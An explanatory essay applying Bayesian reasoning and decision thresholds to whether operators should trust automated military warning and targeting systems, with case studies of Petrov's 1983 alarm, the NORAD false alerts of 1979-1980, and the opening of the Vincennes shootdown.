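# Whether to Trust or Suspect an Automated System Before Attacking

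## What an operator weighs when a system reports a target

Armed forces use radars and computers that track aircraft, missiles and ships, classify them as friendly, hostile or unknown, and sometimes recommend an attack. A person usually has to decide whether to act on the result, and may have only minutes or seconds to do so. Crews have fired on false reports and killed civilians or their own comrades, and operators have dismissed correct warnings.

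Here, a *system* is the automated or autonomous equipment that detects, classifies or recommends targets. Automation in power plants and airliners raises much the same problem. The *operator* is the person who watches the system and can act on, question or overrule its reports, though in many units a *commander* decides whether to fire. A *track* is an object the system is following, with its estimated position, speed and identity.

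When the system reports a hostile track, the operator can attack, hold fire, or take time to check, such as by calling the aircraft on the radio, asking another unit what it sees, or sending someone to look. Attacking a harmless track may kill civilians or be *friendly fire*, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. Holding fire on a hostile track lets it strike. A check can prevent either error, but a hostile target may use that time to attack.

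*Who Goes There* (1993), the US Office of Technology Assessment's review of friendly fire, found that very few incidents came from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all of them, somebody chose to fire and was mistaken about the target. An earlier survey cited in the review attributed only about a quarter of its cases mainly to misidentification, and most to failures of command and control or fire discipline. An operator who doubts a report therefore needs to find out both whether the system is working and where friendly forces are supposed to be.

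### Four ways a report can be wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong target report is an equipment fault, such as a receiver that has drifted, a dead transponder, or an error in the code. The equipment can also work correctly on bad input, such as a mistyped coordinate or a two-year-old database entry that is no longer true. In that case, running the system again on the same data gives the same wrong answer.

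A classification rule that fits the wrong objects is harder to notice. During the Cold War, a NATO gunner could tell friend from enemy by the type of weapon, because each alliance had its own. In the 1991 Gulf War, as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq had the same French aircraft as France. A recognition system could have identified the type correctly and still misled its operator about whose it was. Another rule, which airmen call "guilt by association", treats every aircraft in formation with a known enemy as an enemy, but a friendly fighter chasing that enemy also fits the rule.

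The remaining cause is deliberate deception. An enemy who can produce the right coded reply may pass through a defence as a friend. Deception can also create false doubt, which lets an enemy exploit a force that always stops to question itself. In January 1945, when American artillery opened fire ahead of an attack on the town of Osheim, German tanks nearby began shelling the leading American battalion. The Americans took the shells for their own and halted the barrage, as the Germans intended.

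These causes overlap with those on official lists. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses a US Defense Department definition of failure that covers malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It adds that a failed system may keep functioning in a very altered way. This is difficult for an operator because the display may look the same as it did the day before.

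The cause also determines which checks can help. Evidence is *independent* of a report if it would not be wrong for the same reason. A second radar is independent of a fault in the first, but the same decoy may fool both. A pilot's direct look does not depend on the radar or on the rule in the computer, but it is little use against an enemy who has copied friendly markings.

### From a report to a probability

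How much weight an operator should give a report depends on how likely the target was beforehand. *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2018), a paper on automatic target recognition, describes a hypothetical sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence. An operator might raise that figure to 90% if the bombers were reported over Kiev, but lower it to 0.01% if they were reported over New York City. The adjustments differ because of the *base rate*, which is how often tracks of a given kind are hostile, before anyone considers this report.

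Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the report. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of hostile after the report = odds of hostile before it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the target is hostile than if it is not.

In an illustrative case, a system follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile, so the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 99 before any report. The system flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the harmless ones, the second figure being its *false alarm rate*. On average it flags 9.5 hostile tracks and 19.8 harmless ones, so about 32% of flagged tracks are hostile. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying the initial odds by the likelihood ratio (95 ÷ 2 = 47.5) gives odds of 47.5 to 99, or about 32%. Because harmless tracks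 are so much more common, about two in three flagged tracks are harmless even though the system is right about roughly 98% of all tracks.

| What the operator has | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| No report | none | 1% |
| A flag from a sound system | 47.5 | 32% |
| The same flag on a second display fed by the same sensor | 47.5 × 1 | 32% |
| The flag, plus an independent sensor with a likelihood ratio of 10 | 47.5 × 10 | 83% |
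| A flag from a system whose false alarm rate has risen to 20% | 4.75 | 5% |
| That weaker flag, plus the independent sensor | 4.75 × 10 | 32% |

Once the first display shows the flag, the second will show it whether or not the track is hostile, so it adds no evidence. Two matching screens still feel like confirmation. A fault that raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 20% is just as easy to miss, because the flag looks the same at either rate. Even a one-in-ten chance of this fault matters, because it raises the average false alarm rate to 3.8%, and a flagged track is then hostile about 20% of the time.

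Independence is rarely so clear in the field. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, used invented performance figures to study how to identify aircraft, in work for a US missile defence organisation. When four mediocre sensors together correctly declared half of the hostile aircraft, they also declared about 1% of friends hostile. Adding three more mediocre sensors cut that error to about 0.2%, but the gain depended on the new sensors being uncorrelated with the old ones. Ralston warns that identity information on a command network may come from an earlier observation by a similar sensor, which would make a neighbouring unit's agreement much weaker evidence than it seems. The same problem can arise in software. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, note that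 repeatedly presenting the same input to a system built on Bayesian inference may increase that input's weight.

### When an aircraft does not answer

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded question to an aircraft and expects a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is a friend, but the Office of Technology Assessment says a missing reply is "not positive evidence" of an enemy, since the aircraft may be neutral, or a friend whose transponder is not working.

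An aircraft's failure to reply is evidence that it is hostile, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft reply. Suppose 95% of friendly aircraft reply and no enemy does. Silence is then 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If failing equipment means that only 30% of friendly aircraft reply, silence is only about 1.4 times as likely from an enemy. For an aircraft that other evidence makes as likely hostile as not, silence raises the probability that it is hostile to 95% in the first case and 59% in the second.

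An operator seldom knows which case applies. If there is a one-in-five chance that the equipment is failing in this way, 18% of friends will be silent on average, and a hostile aircraft is only between 5 and 6 times as likely to be silent as a friend. Even a modest suspicion of failure therefore removes most of a missing reply's value as evidence. Neutral aircraft reduce it further. If half of the harmless aircraft in the area carry no military transponder, a hostile aircraft is only about 1.9 times as likely to be silent as a harmless one, even when every set works as designed. Sending the question again does little to help, because whatever blocked the first reply will probably block the next.

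Ralston gives "no reply" a probability of 0.4 for friendly aircraft and 0.9 for hostile ones, which makes silence 2.25 times as likely from a hostile aircraft. The values are arbitrary, but with them silence counts as a weak clue to combine with others. Real crews have had to judge how much silence meant, including Patriot missile crews and, in December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg as the ship's own aircraft returned.

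### How sure is sure enough to fire

A probability does not settle the matter, because the two possible errors have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, *W* the cost of attacking a harmless track, and *M* the cost of letting a hostile one through. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

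*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the *firing threshold*, the probability of hostility above which attacking has a lower expected harm than holding fire. If a wrong attack and a missed threat are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, and falls to 10% if a missed threat is nine times as bad as a wrong attack.

This reasoning comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied it to doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *W* gives the expression above.

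In the illustrative case, a flag that is right 32% of the time justifies an attack only if missing a threat is more than about twice as bad as attacking wrongly. If the flag is right 83% of the time, a commander who considers the two errors equally bad should fire, but one who considers a wrong attack nine times worse should wait. When the first commander fires, the target will still prove harmless about one time in six, so a bad outcome does not by itself show that the decision was bad given what the commander knew.

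Ralston shows that declaring a track hostile requires much stronger evidence when most tracks are friends. With nine friends for every hostile aircraft and the paper's assumed penalties for errors, a "hostile" declaration requires a likelihood ratio of at least 81. The strongest possible combination from the four sensors (no IFF reply, and a hostile indication from each of the other three) reaches 270, so a declaration is possible, but only about 13% of hostile aircraft receive one. When 99% of aircraft are friends, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the required ratio rises to 891. No combination reaches that, so the policy with the lowest penalty for that set of sensors is never to declare anything hostile.

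Military rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to fire, reflect the same trade-off. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, US Navy crews defending an aircraft carrier during hostilities assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show it is friendly or at least not threatening. They do so because one attacker that gets through can disable the ship. Defenders of a large area with several layers of fighters and missiles make the opposite assumption, because an intruder that slips past one layer will meet the next.

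Tank crews who hesitate may die, and the office describes shooters who need less confidence to fire as their sense of danger grows. This is partly sound, because greater danger means a greater *M*. But fear can also distort the estimate of *p*. In training exercises, air defence units were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if "hostile" aircraft had just attacked them. An attack may be a good reason to raise the base rate, but it is not evidence about the particular aircraft overhead. A crew that raises its estimate of *p* because a mistake would be more harmful has counted the danger twice. The threshold formula assumes that probability and harm are estimated separately, as Djulbegovic and colleagues stress in the medical case.

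Human thresholds can also be too high. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) compared calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis with the ones doctors gave by intuition. The calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%, but most doctors would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause than to one they fail to prevent. Gun crews may not share that reluctance, but the finding is a reason not to assume that people under pressure always lean towards action.

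### When a check is worth the delay

A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a missed threat is five times as bad as a wrong attack, so the operator should fire when the probability of a threat is above about 17%. Without a check, the operator should then fire on a flagged track that has a 32% chance of being a threat. If a wrong attack counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from firing is 0.68.

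An operator may also have an independent sensor that shows "hostile" for 80% of hostile tracks and 8% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. Waiting for this sensor and firing only if it agrees lowers the expected loss to 0.38, before counting the risk that a hostile target strikes during the wait. The check is worth the delay if a hostile target has less than about a 23% chance of striking before the sensor's answer arrives.

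On the same figures, a second sensor can change the decision only if the initial probability of hostility is between about 2% and 48%. Below that range, even a "hostile" reading would leave the track under the firing threshold, and above it, even a clear reading would leave the track over. De Rooij and colleagues call the medical versions of these limits the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold, and note that a test with its own cost or harm may not be worth doing even between them. If a missed threat were twenty times as bad as a wrong attack, the operator should fire on the 32% flag without a second check, because the firing threshold would be about 5% and a clear reading would lower the probability of hostility only to about 9%.

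If the operator suspects a fault and puts the false alarm rate at 20%, the flagged track has a 5% chance of being hostile. That is below the 17% threshold for firing, so the operator would hold fire anyway, and waiting for the second sensor does not delay a shot.

Two night actions in the Solomon Islands during the Second World War, both described by the Office of Technology Assessment, show the risks of waiting to identify a target and of firing without identifying it. The American destroyer *Blue* moved slowly towards an unidentified radar contact to get a better look. The contact was the Japanese destroyer *Kawakaze*, which had already identified the *Blue* and tore off its stern with torpedoes. The cruiser *Montpelier* had direct orders to fire at a set of coordinates, but its commander was unsure of the target. He aimed the first salvo to miss and listened on the radio for two minutes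 for complaints. When none came, the *Montpelier* fired to hit. The target was the American destroyer *Spence*, which called for a cease-fire in time to escape damage. The commander was right to check, but radio silence was poor evidence that the target was hostile, since a friendly crew might not realise that a salvo which missed had been meant for them.

### What earlier incidents are worth

An operator has to estimate the system's false alarm rate, partly from tests and partly from its *fault record*. The fault record is what is known of the system's recent failures, repairs and unexplained behaviour.

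A record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system fails in a fraction *f* of trials, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. This is the basis of the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications. No failures in 300 trials still allows a failure rate of about 1%. When nearly all the aircraft in an area are harmless, a false alarm rate of 1% can produce as many false reports as true ones.

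*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case very close to that of the trusted system that suddenly raises an alarm. An experimental programme was screening newborns for rare metabolic disorders. Its first positive came after about 13,000 correct negatives, and the baby was a co-author's daughter. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the absence of earlier false positives had meant a false positive rate of zero, the baby would certainly have been ill. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 13,000, and at that rate the chance of illness is only 1.8%.

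The three authors preferred to combine the record with what experts already believed about the test. They expressed that belief as though it came from 1 false positive in 1,000 earlier trials, then added the 13,000 clean results to get 1 in 14,000. This put the chance that the baby had the disorder at about 5%. They also point out that a "conservative" figure is conservative about only some things, since a pessimistic view of the test makes the illness look less likely. In the same way, an operator who assumes the worst about a weapon system's false alarms guards against a wrong attack but is more likely to miss a threat.

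Adding up cases also works when failures have occurred, but it assumes that the failure rate stays the same, and equipment can break. Suppose an operator has seen a system raise 10 false alarms in 500 harmless tracks, or 2%, and it then flags 4 of the next 10 harmless tracks. Adding these gives 14 in 510, still under 3%, so the operator might wrongly carry on much as before. Four false alarms in ten tracks would happen about 3 times in 100,000 at a rate of 2%, and about 9 times in 100 at a rate of 20%. The cluster is therefore roughly 3,000 times more probable if a fault has raised the rate to 20%. An operator who had thought such a fault a 1-in-100 possibility should now think it about 30 times more likely than not.

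That holds only if the four incidents were separate. If the same patch of odd weather caused all of them, they count as closer to one incident than four. The old incidents also lose most of their weight as evidence if the engineers found the cause and removed it, but not if they just restarted the equipment and the trouble went away.

A long record may also come from conditions unlike the present ones. Ralston expects the performance of identification sensors to vary with range and possibly with altitude and viewing angle, and doubts that anyone could measure all the combinations. Larwood and colleagues recommend comparing a system's accuracy on the data used to build and validate it with its accuracy on data from the place where it will work. They also ask whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, which it often does not. Scharre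 (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls autonomous systems brittle, meaning that they may outperform people in normal conditions but fail badly outside the limits of their programming. Scharre argues that control over such a system depends partly on the operator's ability to predict when it will fail. Three hundred trials without an error over a test range are weak evidence of how a system will perform over a crowded coast with an enemy jamming the radar, and the rule of three applies only to trials of the same kind.

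### Trusting too much and too little

*Automation bias* is relying on a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants. In the illustrative case, two in three flags point to something harmless, so an operator who treats every flag as a confirmed enemy shows this bias. So does an operator who stops looking for other evidence because the system has already given an answer. The Office of Technology Assessment says that new identification equipment with 90% reliability would be adequate as a final check added to existing procedures, but disastrous as a replacement for them.

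*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's advice even though the system is more reliable than the alternative. For example, a system with a 20% false alarm rate may still be more reliable than a tired lookout at night, so an operator who switches it off after one mistake can end up worse informed. Refusing to fire is not always a sign of aversion, because an operator may believe the system's report and still judge the probability to be below the firing threshold.

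Psychologists also distinguish two habits that are both called trust: *compliance*, which is acting when the system raises an alarm, and *reliance*, which is staying at ease when it raises none. False alarms tend to weaken compliance, but designers often accept many of them. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, explain that automated target recognition uses a liberal criterion, which means it flags doubtful objects to reduce the risk of missing a target. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual result in safety-related workplaces, the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often, although experiments differ on how strong it is.

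Missed threats affect how much an operator relies on the system, but they are harder to learn from than false alarms. An operator sees every false alarm and can often find out later that it was false. If a fault keeps threats off the display, the operator may keep relying heavily on the system until one gets through.

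## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. An officer at an early-warning post therefore has good reason to doubt the next warning, but would have half an hour at most to act if it were real. American crews received several false warnings in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet officer received the most famous one in 1983.

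### Five missiles from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of that autumn's NATO exercises.

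The Oko satellites were meant to give the Soviet Union earlier warning of a missile attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, because they detected warheads only after the warheads rose above the horizon. A satellite that detected the launch itself might give 30. Each Oko satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against black space. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) says that the system was accepted for combat duty in 1982, and that it could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect a single launch.

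Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning before it went on to the main early-warning command centre. That night the system reported one launch, then more, up to five. The General Staff may have received the warnings automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that officers there were calling him for more information. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001) states that he took less than five minutes to decide, "largely on a guess", that the report was false.

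At the time of the alarm, Cosmos 1382, the satellite then covering the United States, was in line with the sun and the Malmstrom missile base in Montana. Forden and colleagues suggest that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like missile exhaust. This is now the usual explanation, and later accounts such as Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* give it as fact, but Forden and colleagues call it a guess. Podvig reports that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflections from the sun, which is consistent with their explanation. If it is right, all five reported launches had the same cause, and the last four added little evidence of an attack beyond the first.

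### Petrov's reasons

Petrov expected the United States to open a war with a massive strike, and decided that nobody would start one with just five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he later called this his main reason. It is evidence about the enemy, so it would give some reason to doubt the warning even if the satellites had a perfect record.

Petrov's distrust of the Soviet Oko early-warning satellites was evidence about how reliable they were. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, by Podvig's count. Self-destruct charges, which went off when a satellite lost contact with the ground, destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the Soviets removed the charges in 1983. Petrov also believed that the hardware had been rushed into service. But in most of these failures the satellite stopped working, which could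 make the system miss a launch but not report a false one. The programme's software problems were a better reason to expect a false alarm.

Physics Today and Smithsonian Magazine add that ground radar showed nothing. Radar ought to be the best evidence here, because it detects solid objects and is unaffected by sunlight on clouds. But a missile from Montana takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could detect it only in the last 15. Before then they would show nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a detection had a likelihood ratio of 1. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radars cannot have given him a good reason for his decision, though they may have reassured him later.

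Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov also looked for visual confirmation of a launch before he called the alarm false. Oko satellites carried smaller telescopes that probably gave operators a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light. A person studying that picture might catch an error in the detection software. The picture was probably less useful for recognizing sunlight reflected off clouds, since the smaller telescopes pointed at the same glare from the same place.

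Accounts differ on how Petrov reasoned. Chatham House, the London policy institute, writes that he trusted his "gut feeling", guided by his experience of unreliable equipment. According to Physics Today, he suspected a false alarm when the system reported the first missile, before it had reported all five. Accounts also differ on what he did next. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while Podvig writes that he reported a false alarm to the higher command centre. Most information about Soviet incidents comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and reasons given years later may be tidier than the ones he had that night.

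### The odds that night

Nobody can measure the base rate of nuclear first strikes, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American first strike that year was 1 in 100, and that a new and troublesome system gave one false warning a year but was sure to detect a real attack. The odds that a given warning was real would then be about 1 to 100.

Suppose also that 1 in 50 real attacks, but half of all false alarms, would show as five missiles or fewer after several minutes. The low count is then 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a real attack fall to 1 to 2,500, a chance of 0.04%. The table shows how this chance changes with different values for two of these guesses.

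| How often the system gives a false warning | Chance the warning is real, if 1 attack in 50 looks this small | Chance the warning is real, if 1 attack in 5 looks this small |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Once in 50 years | 2% | 17% |

The right-hand column matters because the five-missile argument depends on what the enemy is planning. An attacker might try to kill the Soviet leadership with a few missiles before it could order retaliation. The Soviets took this seriously enough to build reserve command posts and Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders by rocket. But missiles from Montana were a poor choice for such a strike, because submarine-launched missiles could arrive much sooner and Oko did not cover them.

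A large attack could also have looked small, because the reports came in one after another. The five launches might have been the start of a salvo, or the only ones a poor sensor had detected. The argument that so few launches suggested a false alarm was weakest in the first minute and grew stronger with each minute without a report of a sixth.

On these figures, Petrov's doubts about the system were a stronger reason to think the warning false than his famous remark about the enemy. If the system gave a false warning every year, the chance that the attack was real stays below 1%, even if small first strikes are fairly common. If it gave one every 50 years, the chance that the five missiles were real rises to 17%. A frightened Soviet officer that autumn might have put the yearly risk of attack at 1 in 10, which would raise the 17% to 67%.

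Petrov had good reason to judge the alarm probably false, but not to be certain. He could have learned more from the radars ten minutes later.

### How much depended on him

The Soviet procedures that Podvig describes suggest that the standard account, in which Petrov's judgment averted a nuclear war, overstates his role. If Petrov had validated the warning, the General Staff would still have had to validate it, and possibly another command centre before that. A duty officer would then have set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could have sent a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not give one. The General Staff would then normally have waited until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after a single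 explosion, the leaders might have assumed it was an accident and held back.

A false alarm produces no explosions, so this is a strong argument against the idea that Petrov alone prevented a war. But Podvig also says that the threshold for the preliminary command was "not prohibitively high". That command would have authorised at least one reserve post to order a launch if the post detected explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Senior officers would also have taken a validated warning more seriously than a raw one, although Petrov's centre had little except pictures from the same satellites to check it against. Almost no documents on the incident exist, so nobody can say what the later checks would have concluded.

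### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses missile warnings, falsely showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). The same information appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Petrov doubted his warning because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack, so an officer who relied on the same reasoning in 1979 would have concluded that the attack was real.

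NORAD had been testing software on its live warning computers, and a simulated attack appeared on the real display. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, calls this inadvertent. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), nobody could reproduce the exact failure afterwards. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was not given the money.

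Three headquarters had the same picture of an attack, but it came from one source, so their agreement was no evidence that the attack was real. The warning had to be checked against the sensors. After six minutes, satellite data had failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first false data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. By then bomber crews had boarded their aircraft, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

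Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recorded that one of these false reports nearly reached President Carter. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. The assistant rang again a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

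### A failed circuit, June 1980

By June 1980 the command posts could check NORAD's warnings directly, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The warning satellites and a coastal radar called Pave Paws sent their data straight to NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and a reserve command post. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three. Each of those three therefore had two displays for submarine-launched missiles, and a fault in NORAD's messages could affect only one of them. The northern radars that detected land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so SAC had to telephone to learn what they showed.

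At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display of NORAD's results showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and some minutes later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

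Within minutes, officers at all the posts had concluded that the data were false. The sensors showed no launches, and the numbers didn't follow any pattern that an attack would produce. The posts were also receiving different numbers, which strongly suggested a fault because a single attack should look much the same at every post.

The fault was in a 46-cent circuit. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. When the circuit failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of its own outgoing messages, so its officers could tell SAC that the sensors had detected no missiles, but they could not see the message that had alarmed it.

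Officers doubted the alert long before they cancelled it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the incident minute by minute and finds that it lasted 33 minutes. Near the end, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. The Pacific Command's airborne command post then took off, even though NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater explain the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew. The 2023 paper calls this explanation "way too generous" and argues that officers followed their checklists when they should have trusted the sensors.

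The senators judged that the people in the system had worked properly and that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Nobody took an irreversible step, which supports the senators' view. But officers who could see that the sensors showed nothing should not have needed half an hour to stand down.

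SAC's order to start engines was easier to defend. Missiles from a submarine could arrive within minutes, and crews could shut the engines down again, so starting them was justified at a much lower probability of attack than a retaliatory strike would be. The order still carried risk. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, and a US defence official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have gone further if the false warning had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

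### The repeat three days later

An earlier sign had come on 28 May, when displays at two command posts briefly showed 2,020 and 9,000 missiles. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody called a conference. NORAD told the senators that computer and communications errors of this kind happened perhaps two or three times a year. It had kept no records of them, so an officer on 3 June had almost no history of faults to consult.

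After 3 June, NORAD restored the same computer configuration to reproduce the error, while the computers were still connected to the other posts. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written the same day, described the data as almost identical to those of 3 June and reported that officers had settled the matter below the level of a threat assessment conference. (GAO lists such a conference for 6 June, probably in error.) The lower-level conference ended about four minutes after the first false display, but SAC continued its own alert for another 13 minutes.

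By then, the same display was much weaker evidence of an attack. At two or three errors a year, the chance of one on any given day is under 1%. If engineers were trying to reproduce the error and had, say, a one-in-three chance of succeeding that day, a false display became about 50 times more likely, and the display's likelihood ratio fell to a fiftieth of its earlier value. SAC's duty officer had little discretion to take this into account, because standing instructions were to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack.

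Hart and Goldwater also worried that crews might mistake a real attack for a false alarm, and asked whether the crews could have dealt with an attack that followed stray data. On 6 June, a real attack would have arrived among false reports that officers had good reason to dismiss. The officers could not have told the real reports from the false ones using NORAD's messages alone, and would have had to check the direct displays.

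The repeat helped the engineers trace the fault to the circuit, but the diagnosis was never quite certain. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert.

### A second angle and a second kind of sensor

NORAD removed the missile count from the filler message and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. It also moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million. A new instruction required SAC's duty officers, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors before they alerted the bombers.

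The American system used two different kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor and radars track the missile itself, so a natural event that sets off one will rarely set off the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack, and in October 1979 another radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch. Neither object had the hot exhaust that satellites detect when a missile is launched. Using two kinds of sensor does not protect against errors that enter after their data have been combined, as happened in November 1979 and June 1980. In those cases the crews had to check the data from before the error entered.

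In May 1984 the Soviets added a second viewing angle by placing an early-warning satellite, Cosmos 1546, in a fixed position over the Atlantic, from which it could observe the American missile fields continuously. Forden and colleagues see this as consistent with their explanation of Petrov's alarm, since sunlight reflected off a cloud towards one satellite should miss the other. But Podvig points out that the new satellite was the same first-generation type, so a design fault could still affect both.

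Radar did not share that weakness, and Soviet plans had used it as the check since 1972. Waiting for radar would have used up about 15 of the 30 minutes of warning that the satellites were meant to provide.

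## Two airliners shot down: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

An air defence crew usually knows that an aircraft is there but may have only a few minutes to identify it, whereas early-warning officers may have half an hour to decide whether a missile exists. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer held correct data about the airliner, but its officers acted on false spoken reports. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 outside Tehran, killing 176. By Iran's account, the crew relied on a radar that was pointing the wrong way.

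### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The *Vincennes* was one of the American warships protecting merchant shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. It carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers use a long-range radar to track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. The main source on the case is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the admiral who led the inquiry. His team could compare the ship's data tapes, second by second, with what the crew remembered.

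The crew of the *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake the year before. In April 1988 Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas airfield during a battle with American ships, and in late June Iran had moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and from 10:13 the *Vincennes* exchanged fire with them. When one of its guns jammed, the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the command centre.

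Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, at 10:17. Civil and military aircraft share the airport. The flight's route ran almost directly over the *Vincennes*.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the data tapes | Aboard the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
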